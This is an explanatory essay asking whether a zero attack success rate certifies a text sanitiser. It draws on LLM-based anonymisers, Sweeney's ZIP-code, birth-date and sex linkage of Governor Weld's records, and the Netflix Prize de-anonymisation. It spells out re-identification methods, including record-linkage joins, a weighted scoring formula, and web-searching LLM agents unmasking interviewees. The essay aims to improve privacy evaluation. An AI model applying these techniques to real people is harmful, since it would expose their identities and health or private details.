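# Does a zero attack success rate certify a text sanitiser? Evidence from the re-identification of anonymised data

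## What is a text sanitiser, and what does its attack success rate measure?

A text sanitiser is a program that removes, masks or rewrites personal information in a document before other people see it. Hospitals use sanitisers on clinical notes before researchers study them, and companies use them on customer conversations before training a model on the text. Some run on a user's own computer and clean up a question before it reaches a chatbot's operator. Older sanitisers mostly match patterns, such as strings formatted like phone numbers. Many newer ones use large language models, which can also detect details that identify somebody only in context.

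Developers often test a sanitiser by having a person or a model try to recover the personal details from the cleaned text. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these attempts that succeed. Some developers report an ASR of zero, which is easy to read as proof of safety, and the papers do not always include caveats against that reading. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting the prompts people send to language models and found that more than half discussed no limitations.

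### Three designs

The simplest design is the masker, which returns the same text with some words blanked out. OpenAI released one, called Privacy Filter, in April 2026. The model labels every word or word fragment in a single pass, then joins the labels into spans of eight kinds: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, the model masks the names, the launch date, a file number and the sender's contact details in a work email about a product launch, but leaves everything else about the project.

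A masker can also replace personal details with false ones instead of leaving blanks. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes one that replaces names with false names and card numbers with false card numbers. The chatbot receives a sentence that reads normally, and a program on the user's device restores the real values in the answer. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) cautions US agencies that some tools which only mask personal information cannot de-identify data.

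A rewriter is a sanitiser that rewords the text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built one called AURA for interview transcripts. A model with web search first lists personal attributes that could identify the particular speaker, in addition to a standard set that includes age, sex, location and occupation. A model then repeatedly guesses these attributes from the text and rewrites it to prevent the guesses, until it can infer nothing more or reaches the round limit. AURA turns the changed passages into gaps and drafts several sets of replacements. It scores each set on how much personal information still leaks and how much research value it loses, and prioritises privacy when choosing among them. Before anyone measures the output, AURA has therefore already revised the text against one attacker that its developers chose.

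The third design, the auditor, reads text that another program has produced and decides whether to release it, but does not edit it. It can block only the leaks it recognises. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot Claude, has an auditor as its last layer of protection. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that the system groups similar conversations, drops groups with too few users, and has a model summarise each remaining group without private details. An auditing model then reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information. The auditor scores privacy from 1 (worst) to 5, and according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a group should be removed if its summary scores 2 or below.

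### One note, sanitised and attacked

Take an invented clinic note.

> Ruth Alder, 58, seen 3 June, phone 555 0142. Harbour pilot at Port Averill, the only woman in the job there. Tremor in right hand for six weeks. Parkinson's disease; started levodopa. Worried about her licence.

The name and the phone number are direct identifiers: each points to one person by itself. The age, the sex, the job and the port are quasi-identifiers, which name nobody alone but can single someone out in combination. The annotation rules of *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of court cases for testing sanitisers, add that quasi-identifiers do their work together with "public background knowledge". That addition turns out to matter a great deal. A masker might return this:

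> NAME, 58, seen DATE, phone NUMBER. Harbour pilot at Port Averill, the only woman in the job there. Tremor in right hand for six weeks. Parkinson's disease; started levodopa. Worried about her licence.

The masker has worked as designed. None of OpenAI's eight categories covers age, occupation or diagnosis, and a masker built on a similar list may well leave the port in the text too, because it is not a home address.

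An attacker can identify the person in the note without undoing the masking. The attacker searches for "woman harbour pilot Port Averill", opens a profile in the local newspaper and reads the name. The profile is auxiliary information, meaning anything an attacker knows or can find outside the released data. Matching the note to it is a linkage attack. Neither text alone links Ruth Alder to Parkinson's disease, but anyone who has both can learn that she has it.

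A rewriter might do better:

> A patient in late middle age who works in shipping has had a tremor in one hand for some weeks and has started levodopa. The patient worries about being able to keep working.

The same search no longer identifies anyone. But levodopa is a standard drug for Parkinson's, so an attacker with a little medical knowledge can infer the diagnosis that the rewriter removed. This is attribute inference, which means deducing a hidden fact about a person, with or without learning who the person is. Whether an auditor placed after either program helps depends on what it checks. If it only looks for names, it passes both versions. To find the problem with the first version, it would have to check how many women pilot ships at Port Averill.

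Whether any of this counts against the sanitiser depends on the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *PromptGraph*, Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker operates the chatbot and sees the sanitised prompt, the chatbot's reply and the published sanitising procedure, but never the original prompt or the table used to restore it. They exclude break-ins to the user's own device and attacks that use records specific to the user. The second exclusion would arguably put the newspaper profile of Ruth Alder outside the test.

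In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack. For instance, an attacker who knows that a masker has no label for occupations will look for occupations first.

### What the rate counts

If *n* is the number of trials and *s* the number that met the evaluator's definition of success, then

ASR = *s* / *n*.

An ASR is easy to calculate, but its meaning depends mostly on what the tester decided beforehand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability of success, which the threat model must define. Their examples come from jailbreaking, or coaxing chatbots into breaking their rules, but the argument also applies to text sanitisers.

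In his evaluation, Jathanna gave 100 disguised queries to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and asked it to recover the original details. The model was told that a program had replaced details and which types it had replaced, so the attack was minimally adaptive. It recovered none of the 196 values, an attack success rate of zero. When the details were replaced with blanks instead of false values, the same attack recovered 3 of the 196, or 1.53%.

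The records are the first thing to check. Jathanna's queries came from a synthetic set about made-up people, so a search engine would have had nothing to find. Li and colleagues ran a web-searching agent over 1,250 real interviews and kept only the 53 in which it found verifiable evidence pointing to a particular person or a small group. A zero attack success rate is harder to achieve on those 53 interviews than on Jathanna's queries.

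The attack success rate depends just as much on the attacks used and what the attacker may consult. Li and colleagues had three models with web search try to re-identify people from the 53 transcripts after one version of AURA had rewritten them. Gemini-3-Flash re-identified none, GPT-5.1 re-identified 4, and GPT-5.4-mini re-identified 6. The texts were the same each time, so a team that had tried only Gemini-3-Flash would have reported a rate of zero. Li and colleagues rightly claim no protection against arbitrary future models. Earlier language-model rewriters had been tested only against models without web search, according to *AgentDoxx* (2026), and such models could never have found the page about Ruth Alder.

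An ASR also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, which gives a 98% chance. A tester who makes one attempt per record and a tester who counts a record as broken if any of 392 attempts succeeds may both call their result an ASR.

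Definitions of success vary even more. Jathanna counted a success when the attacker's reply contained an original value word for word, ignoring capitals. An attacker who answered "the woman who pilots ships at Port Averill" would have failed by that rule. Gu and colleagues applied two definitions to the same sanitiser in the same setting. Attackers recovered the exact hidden value 4.5% of the time, but inferred its type or meaning 34.7% of the time. *Privasis* (2026) also distinguishes between values that remain in the text and values that a model can guess.

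In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) define success by whether an attacker could identify the person. The attack succeeds if it recovers any direct identifier, or quasi-identifiers that give a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right individual out of the US population.

A judge must also apply the definition, and this may be a string match, a panel of experts or another language model. Judges make mistakes, which can distort the measured rate more for one system than for another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

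A single rate also doesn't distinguish an attacker who guesses at every target from one who names a match only when sure. Precision is the share of an attacker's named matches that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly names. Suppose an attacker looks at 100 notes, names 10 people and gets 9 right. Her recall is 9%, which is also the ASR if every note counts as a trial. Her precision is 90%, which is the figure that matters to the nine people she identified.

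Developers also use the terms precision and recall for maskers, but with different meanings. Precision is the share of blanked passages that really were personal information, and recall is the share of personal information that the masker blanked. OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall for Privacy Filter on one public benchmark, and adds that the model is neither an anonymisation tool nor a compliance certification. This caution is justified because masking recall counts every miss equally. Missing a date of birth lowers recall no more than missing a gender, though the date does far more to narrow down who the person could be.

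Krčo and colleagues measured re-identification directly, on synthetic texts that included medical appointments. After Presidio, Microsoft's widely used masking tool, had masked the texts, their attacker re-identified 41% of people whose details appeared in standard form and 77% of those whose details appeared in odd formats or slang. They also tested an iterative rewriter from earlier research. The re-identification rate for standard-form details was 2% when the rewriter was given the exact list of attributes that the test would score, but 56% when it was given Presidio's generic lists. A low ASR may therefore partly reflect how much the sanitiser's operator knew about what would be tested.

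### Three claims a zero might support

Suppose a developer has made all these choices, run the trials and counted no successes. There are at least three things the developer might go on to say:

- (a) These attacks failed on these records.
- (b) Attacks and records drawn the same way would rarely succeed.
- (c) No attacker within a stated threat model succeeds above a stated rate.

Claim (a) reports what happened, and it is true if the judge made no mistakes. Claim (b) is an inference from a sample. It needs trials that resemble the future cases the developer has in mind, and the number of trials determines, through confidence bounds, how low a rate "rarely" can mean. Only (c) is certification, because certifying a sanitiser means justifying a claim about attacks that no one has tested.

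Claims (b) and (c) differ more than they may appear to. If *p*(*A*) is the chance that attacker *A* succeeds, (b) concerns the average *p*(*A*) over attackers like those in the test, while (c) concerns the largest *p*(*A*) among all attackers the threat model allows. If 99 attackers read Ruth Alder's masked note without a search engine and fail, and one more uses a search engine and succeeds, the average is 1% and the maximum is 100%. Testing another thousand attackers without a search engine would make the estimate in (b) more precise but would not change the maximum in (c).

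Establishing (c) requires an argument that covers every permitted attacker at once, usually based on how the sanitiser produces its output. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, provides such arguments. Tamkin and colleagues found these guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich text and relied on layers of protection and empirical tests.

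Jathanna does offer an argument of the right form. He reasons that a false value drawn at random has no statistical relationship to the true one, so no model, whatever its size, can work out the true value from the false one. He calls the resulting guarantee, that no real personal value leaves the device, "unconditional". His reasoning is persuasive for values the program has replaced, and would be just as persuasive without the 100 queries he ran, though he grants that the surrounding words may still narrow the possibilities to almost nothing. But the program replaces only what it detects, and Jathanna lists medical record numbers, writing style and unusual professional circumstances among the things it does not detect. He gives the example of a query whose writer mentions being "the only radiologist" at a named regional hospital. The query contains no name, number or email address, but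 it identifies the writer about as well as Ruth Alder's job identifies her.

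## How did ZIP code, birth date and sex identify patients?

A rare job such as Ruth Alder's can identify a person almost by itself, and more common details can do the same when someone combines enough of them. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, used ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex to find the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in insurance data that contained no names.

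### The join

The insurance data came from the state's Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), a paper mainly about making each record match at least *k* − 1 others, describes how Sweeney identified Weld's records. The commission held data on about 135,000 employees and their families, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. Because it believed the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney then paid twenty dollars for the voter registration list for Cambridge, where Weld lived.

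These are some of the fields in the two tables:

| Only in the insurance data | In both | Only in the voter list |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, visit date, diagnosis, procedure, medication, total charge | ZIP code, birth date, sex | Name, address, party, date registered, date last voted |

A program takes the three shared fields from a medical record and looks for voters with the same values. If it finds several, the record could belong to any of them. If it finds only one, it can copy that voter's name and address onto the record.

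Six people on the Cambridge list had Weld's birth date. Three were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Anyone with both tables could therefore attach his name to the diagnoses, procedures and medications in the matching insurance record. The list covered only about 55% of Cambridge residents, as Barth-Jones points out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). But newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay in detail, which gave a second way to check the match.

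*Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (Sweeney, 1997) reports that a researcher who received the commission's data, which included full birth dates, said she needed only the year of birth. On average, 3 people in the data shared a full birth date and sex, while 1,125 shared a birth year and sex. Leaving out the day and month would have made linkage much harder without making the data less useful to her.

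### The chance of being alone

A short calculation suggests that many people besides Weld are unique on the same three fields. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, multiplies two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates to get 365,000 possible combinations for the 54,805 voters in Cambridge. Most combinations must therefore match no voter, and a voter has a good chance of sharing hers with nobody else.

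To put a number on that chance, assume that *N* people fall evenly and independently over *M* combinations. Each other person has a 1/*M* chance of landing in the voter's combination, so the chance that all *N* − 1 of them miss it is

(1 − 1/*M*)^(*N* − 1) ≈ exp(−*N*/*M*).

For Cambridge, *N*/*M* is 0.15 and the chance of being alone is about 86%.

Real people don't spread evenly, though. Nobody under 18 can vote, few voters are over 90, and Cambridge, with two large universities, has a great many people in their twenties. People in the crowded combinations have company, and the empty combinations elsewhere do nothing to help the attacker. The 1997 paper allows a check on how much this matters, because Sweeney counted how many Cambridge voters really were unique on one or two fields:

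| Fields | Possible combinations | Even-spread estimate | Actual share unique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birth date | 36,500 | 22% | 12% |
| Birth date and sex | 73,000 | 47% | 29% |
| Birth date and five-digit ZIP code | 182,500 | 74% | 69% |

The formula's estimate is too high each time, so the 86% for all three fields is probably somewhat high as well. Even so, 97% of the voters had a unique combination of birth date and full postal code, which is longer than five digits.

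The population of the ZIP code matters too. Cook's *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* assumes an average ZIP code of 9,330 people and a life expectancy of 78 years, which gives 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex. In ten simulations, between 84.3% and 85.7% of residents had a unique combination, and Cook's formula gives 84.8%. But many ZIP codes have almost no residents and a few have very many, as one of Cook's readers objected, so the average person lives in a ZIP code with more people than the average one.

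If 25,000 people are spread across the same 56,940 combinations, the proportion who are unique falls to about 64%. Two ZIP codes with 5,000 and 45,000 residents also average 25,000, but only about 50% of their residents would be unique, because most of them live in the larger one.

### 87% or 63%?

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to have a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full birth date. With town in place of ZIP code, the figure is 53% in her abstract but 58.4% in her results table. With county, it is 18%.

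In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) repeated the analysis with 2000 census data and found that ZIP code, sex and birth date uniquely identified 63% of the population. He got 61% with 1990 data, so the ten years between the censuses explain almost none of the difference from Sweeney's figure. Golle could not explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he guessed that part of it came from the 1990 census tables, which gave ages by ZIP code only in broad bands.

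Sweeney's working paper does set out her counting rule, and I𝗍 probably accounts for much of the gap.

Sweeney divided each ZIP code's residents into eight age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. She counted everyone in a band as unique if there were no more people than combinations, and no one as unique otherwise.

A ZIP code with 200 men and 200 women at each age from 25 to 34 has 4,000 people and 7,300 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so under Sweeney's rule all 4,000 are unique. But some of them would share a combination by chance, and the even-spread formula gives about 2,300 unique people. One of Cook's readers noticed Sweeney's rule and suspected that it made the estimate too high.

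Golle started from the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code, assumed that births fall evenly across the year, and calculated how many people would share a birthday with no one else in their group. This is the same even-spread reasoning, but he applied it only within small groups, where it is much safer. The example's groups of 200 are realistic, since Golle found that, for people under 50, the median group sharing a ZIP code, sex and birth year had about 200 members.

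Sweeney's rule can also undercount unique residents. The ZIP code of the State University of New York at Stony Brook had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24 but only 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex for that age group, so she counted none of them as unique. The formula gives an estimate of about 1,600. If 286 fewer people in that age group had lived there, she would have counted all of the remaining 4,380 as unique.

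If the rule is the main cause of the gap, Sweeney's figures should be too high for full birth dates, when most bands have combinations to spare, and too low for coarser dates, when most bands are overfull. The published figures fit that pattern, although they come from different censuses and so are not a clean test:

| Detail of birth date | ZIP code, Sweeney | ZIP code, Golle | County, Sweeney | County, Golle |
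|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day, month and year | 87.1% | 63.3% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| Month and year | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Year only | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.00004% | 0.0% |

Sweeney later described the 87% more carefully. *How unique am I?*, a page on AboutMyInfo, a website she built to let people check their own details, gives the figure as "at most 87 percent". That is close to right, because the overfull bands, where she counted nobody as unique, held only 13% of the population. By the formula, no more than 37% of the people in such a band would be unique, so these bands could add less than five percentage points. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013), a later review, gives "more than 60%".

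Under either method, removing the day of birth leaves only about 4% of people unique by ZIP code. For anyone deciding what to release, this drop from the first row to the second matters more than the difference between 87% and 63%. The safe-harbour provision of the US health-privacy rules now goes further and allows only the year of birth.

### From unique to named

Sweeney's working paper treats unique people as identified ones when it estimates that an Illinois hospital dataset would lead to "753,000 patients being identified per year". The dataset covered about a million hospital stays a year, and she estimates that 75.3% of Illinois residents are unique on the three fields. Near the end of the paper, she writes that knowing unique people exist and identifying them are "not exactly the same".

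To name a unique patient, an attacker also needs a list that includes the patient, with the same ZIP code and birth date that the hospital recorded. If the patient is missing from the list, the join usually returns no match. But if the patient was not unique, and the list includes one other person with the same ZIP code, birth date and sex, the join returns a single match to the wrong person.

An attacker with other knowledge may not need a patient's details to be unique in the population. In an example from Sweeney's 1997 paper, a children's hospital releases its patients' ages and cities, and exactly one patient is over 45. Thousands of people of that age live in the city, so an attacker couldn't identify the patient from a voter list, but a nurse who remembers the patient could recognise the record.

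*Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name* (Sweeney, Abu and Winn, 2013) measured how often linkage gives the right name. The Personal Genome Project publishes DNA and health information from volunteers, whose consent form does not promise privacy. Of the 1,130 profiles that were public in September 2011, 579 included a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The researchers looked for names in a sample of voter registrations, on a public-records website, and in participants' uploaded files, some of which had the owner's name in the filename. The project's staff then checked the names.

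The three methods together produced names for 241 of the 579 profiles (42%). The staff found that 84% of the names were right, or up to 97% if nicknames count as matches, such as "Jim" for "James". Precision was therefore 84 to 97%, and recall over all 579 profiles was about 35 to 40%.

These figures overstate how many patients the three fields identified, because some names came straight from filenames and needed no linkage. The published overlaps between the methods also don't add up to 241, so it is hard to say how many of the names depended on demographics. The voter data alone give a cleaner measurement. They produced a single name for 130 profiles, and 121 of those names were right, a precision of 93% and a recall of 21%. The public-records website produced 156 names, of which 87% were right.

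A recall of 21% is far below the 63% of Americans whom Golle estimated to be unique. The researchers had only about 72% of voter registrations, by their own estimate, and not everyone registers. Some participants had probably moved since filling in their profiles. Sweeney and colleagues think this was a bigger problem for the public-records search, which they ran in 2013. A complete and current list would probably have identified more people. With a voter list for the wrong state, an attacker would have identified nobody and could have reported a success rate of zero on the same 579 profiles.

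### A text sanitiser from 1996

Sweeney had also built a text sanitiser, the Scrub System, which she presented in 1996. It looked for personal details in doctors' letters and notes and replaced them with invented ones. It used templates and lists of general knowledge, such as common first names and surnames. In more than 3,000 letters between doctors, it found 99 to 100% of the personally identifying references. Plain search-and-replace found 30 to 60%, or up to 84% with cues such as the word "Dear". Scrub's recall was at least as high as the 98.04% OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter, although the two figures come from different texts.

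Sweeney nevertheless wrote in the 1997 paper that Scrub "cannot guarantee anonymity". Her example is a short case history of a girl who set fire to her home at three, whose parents divorced when she was four, and who entered foster care at five after stabbing her nursery teacher with scissors. It contains no name, address, birth date or ZIP code for Scrub to replace, but probably only one child has that history, and a local news report could supply her name.

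## How did film ratings identify Netflix subscribers?

A neighbour could recognise the girl in Sweeney's example from what had happened to her, although nobody would call those events identifying fields. Film ratings turned out to identify people in much the same way, though they look far more harmless. In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, published the ratings of 480,189 subscribers without their names. Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, released the first draft of a paper showing that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find the rest.

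### What Netflix released

Netflix offered a million dollars to a team that could predict which films its customers would like 10% more accurately than its own program did. Contestants received about 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films. Each rating included a random subscriber number, the film's title and year, a score from one to five stars, and the date.

According to Netflix's (2006) contest rules, the company had removed all personal information that identified customers. It had also altered some customers' records by deleting ratings, inserting false ones and changing dates. Netflix's own program predicted ratings with the same accuracy, to four decimal places, on the altered and original data, which suggests that the changes were small.

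Netflix said on the contest website that the data held no customer information that should stay private. It argued that even a subscriber who knew all her own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because Netflix had released less than a tenth of its complete dataset and had perturbed that portion. It added that somebody who knows all her own ratings has no privacy problem anyway. That is true, but the risk comes from people who know a few of somebody else's ratings, such as a boss who has chatted with an employee about films.

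Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, checked how much Netflix had altered the data it released. They asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these histories in the released data. One differed in 1 of 306 ratings, and the other in 5 of 229. These counts may overstate Netflix's changes, since the acquaintances could have changed some ratings later. The researchers couldn't tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted, though they guessed very few.

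### Scoring the records

Sweeney's join needs exact matches, so one wrong digit in a birth date is enough to lose the patient. An attacker who half remembers a conversation about films needs a more forgiving method. Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm compares what the attacker knows with every released record and gives each record a score:

score = Σ *w* × (e^(−|Δ*r*|/1.5) + e^(−|Δ*t*|/30)), with *w* = 1/log *n*

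The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. Δ*r* is the difference in stars between the attacker's information and the record, Δ*t* is the difference in days, and *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs and absolute values. Read literally, that version would reward some large errors, so the one above is presumably what the researchers meant.)

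A film adds most when both the stars and the date match, and adds smoothly less as the differences grow. The weight *w* makes rare films count for more. Hundreds of thousands of people may have seen a blockbuster, so knowing that the target saw it narrows the search very little. The researchers chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because they worked best on this dataset. They defend this tuning by arguing that a real attacker would do the same.

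The algorithm divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a ratio the researchers call the eccentricity. It declares the highest-scoring record a match only if this ratio exceeds 1.5.

Suppose an attacker remembers three films that a colleague rated in March, and the dataset has only three records. With logarithms to base 10 (the base makes no difference to the ratio), and with a film adding nothing if the record lacks it, the scores are as follows:

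| Film | Raters | Weight | Attacker's information | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | 5 stars, 1 March | 5 stars, 4 March | 5 stars, 1 March | 4 stars, 31 March |
| Documentary | 1,000 | 0.33 | 4 stars, 10 March | 3 stars, 16 March | Not rated | 4 stars, 9 May |
| Silent film | 100 | 0.50 | 2 stars, 20 March | 2 stars, 4 April | Not rated | Not rated |
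| **Score** | | | | **1.63** | **0.40** | **0.55** |

For the silent film in record 1, the star ratings match and the dates are 15 days apart, so the film adds 0.5 × (1 + e^(−15/30)), or 0.80, to the record's score. That is twice what record 2 gets for matching the blockbuster perfectly. Record 1 scores about 2 standard deviations higher than record 3, and the algorithm accepts it as the match even though all of its dates and one of its ratings are wrong.

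Suppose that record 3 also contains the silent film, with one star on 19 April. Record 3's score rises to 1.00, and record 1's lead shrinks to about 1.3 standard deviations. Record 1 still has the highest score, but the algorithm reports no match.

This caution addresses Netflix's point that it released only a sample. If the colleague's record isn't in the release, a stranger's record will still score highest, and a careless attacker would mistake it for hers. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for this by running the algorithm on a target, deleting the target's record and running it again. With enough information about the target, the algorithm usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second.

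### What a few ratings were enough to do

For the main experiments, the researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge. They picked a released record at random, took a few ratings from it, introduced errors, and gave the result to the algorithm as if an attacker had learned it somewhere. These are the main results they give:

| Films the attacker knows | Stars | Dates | Records singled out |
|---|---|---|---:|
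| 8, of which 2 may be completely wrong | Exact | Within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 | Exact | Within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 outside the 500 most-rated films, of which 2 may be wrong | Exact | Unknown | 84% |

The 68% figure is perhaps the most striking, but it requires knowing to within three days when someone rated a film, and few people know that about a colleague. The 84% figure requires no dates. It does require ratings of less popular films, but 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500, and 80% had rated at least ten.

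An attacker who can't single out a record can still narrow the search. For the 32% of records that two films and dates could not pin down, the missing information fell from 19 bits to about 3, equivalent to cutting some 480,000 candidates to about eight. Another fact about the target might then be enough to identify them. In some of the experiments, knowing roughly how many films the target had rated more than doubled the chance of a complete identification, even when the estimate was off by 50%.

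All three percentages in the table assume that the target's record is in the release. Netflix had about 4 million subscribers at the end of 2005, according to *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, and it released the records of almost one in eight. An attacker with the knowledge in the first row would therefore identify a randomly chosen Netflix customer only about 12% of the time. Sampling lowers the attacker's recall by protecting the customers whom Netflix left out, but it does very little for the 480,189 whose records anyone could download.

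### Fifty users of a film website

The simulations assumed that an attacker already had a few of a subscriber's ratings. So Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. They used data from only about 50 IMDb users because the site's terms restrict automated collection.

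The algorithm found strong matches for two of the users. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second best for one user and 15 for the other. The first match depended mainly on ratings and the second mainly on dates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2 standard deviations. Some of those gaps may have passed the threshold of 1.5 from the simulations, but the researchers claimed only the two strong matches.

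Nobody confirmed that the two matches were right. The researchers had no list of true answers, so they relied on the size of the gaps, which are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, this is weaker evidence than Sweeney and colleagues had for the Personal Genome Project, whose staff checked the names.

Two matches among 50 IMDb users is an attack success rate of 4%, but the researchers warn against reading this as the share of IMDb users an attacker could identify. They didn't know how many of the 50 used Netflix. Even if all of them had, only about six would have been in the release, which included one subscriber in eight. The rate depends at least as much on how many of the 50 were in the release as on how well Netflix had anonymised the records.

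For one of the two subscribers, the researchers looked at what the Netflix record added to the public IMDb ratings. It included strong opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and ratings of two films about Jesus and two titles with mainly gay themes. The earlier version of the paper guessed freely from such ratings, even about the person's body size. The later version cautions against drawing conclusions from film preferences alone and argues that whether to reveal these opinions was the subscriber's choice. This is the better argument, because the harm of exposing a private list doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it correctly.

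One commenter on KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010) objected that the research had shown only that some people could be identified, not everyone. Narayanan and Shmatikov had already replied to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that what matters is whether the data compromise any subscribers at all, whatever the average subscriber thinks about privacy. They are surely right when it comes to judging Netflix's assurance, since the company had made it to every customer in the dataset, but the commenter has a point about estimating how much harm the release did.

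### Why there is no list of fields to delete

A hospital that reads Sweeney's work can draw up a short list of fields to fix, starting with the birth date, but Netflix had no such simple option.

A table of the Netflix data has a row for each subscriber and a column for each of nearly 18,000 films. Most subscribers have rated only a small fraction of the films, so nearly all the cells are empty. In data this sparse, hardly any subscriber has a close match. To measure this, the researchers divided the number of films that two subscribers had both rated by the number that at least one of them had rated. Two subscribers who had each rated 100 films would need to have 67 in common to score above 0.5. For the vast majority of subscribers, no one else in the dataset scored that high, even though the measure ignores the star ratings and their dates.

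A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why a few films then go so far. Suppose that no other subscriber has rated more than half of the target's films, and that the attacker knows *m* of those films, picked at random. The chance that a particular stranger has rated all *m* is at most about (1/2)^*m*. With *N* subscribers in the dataset, the expected number of strangers who fit is therefore at most

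*N* × (1/2)^*m*.

For *N* = 480,189 and *m* = 26, this is less than 0.01. The real attack needed far fewer than 26 films because it also used star ratings and dates and gave extra weight to rare films.

Each additional film halves the number of strangers who fit, so adding more people to the dataset does little to protect them. With ten times as many subscribers, the attacker would need only three more films to keep that number below 0.01. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, a later study, also concludes that a dataset's size does not prevent re-identification.

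Deleting columns doesn't help much either. Rare films identify people best, but according to Narayanan and Shmatikov, rare items together make up most of the entries in datasets of this kind. If Netflix had removed the stars and dates and kept only the list of films each person had rated, that list would still have revealed about as much as the full data for most records. Nobody can sort the films into identifying ones and sensitive ones, because a film that helps to identify one subscriber, who recommends it to everybody at work, may be one that another subscriber would never mention.

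Enough random noise would defeat the algorithm, but the researchers suspected it would also make the data useless for the contest. A colleague, Matthew Wright, suggested releasing the data without the film titles. The researchers thought this would make the attack harder but not impossible.

A text sanitiser that masks a fixed list of categories has a similar problem with long conversations. Someone who chats with a customer-service bot for a year may mention dozens of films, restaurants and trips. None of OpenAI's eight categories covers these details, and a language model can now collect them from text and match them to other records.

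### Searches, phones and credit cards

Netflix had a recent warning when it released its data. In August 2006 the internet company AOL had posted the searches of 658,000 subscribers (UPI, *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life*, 2006), with numbers in place of names. The *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. The newspaper's report, quoted in Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006), mentions searches for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. A reporter read her some of the searches, and she confirmed they were hers.

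Movements identify people too. De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four pieces of outside information, each a place and an approximate time, were enough to single out most people in a mobile-phone dataset. The share varies between datasets, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for phone users in Shenzhen, China.

Card purchases give a similar result. *Unique in the shopping mall* (De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) studied three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, and found that four purchases, known only by shop and day, singled out 90% of them. The team then blurred the data by merging shops into groups of 350 and days into 15-day periods. Four purchases with approximate prices now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. Testing the blurred data only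 against attackers who knew four purchases would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk from attackers who knew more.

The phone and card studies measured how many people were unique, as Golle did with birth dates, and did not attach names to anyone.

### The lawsuit and the second contest

In their open letter to Netflix (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov recall that the company at first called their claims "absolutely without merit". In August 2009 it announced a second contest, with data that would also include demographic details about customers. The legal scholar Paul Ohm thought Netflix had behaved "pretty responsibly" the first time, since it had consulted computer scientists and perturbed the data, and other experts had also seemed surprised by how easy the attack was. But in *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* (2009), he was astonished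 that it planned to release customer data again.

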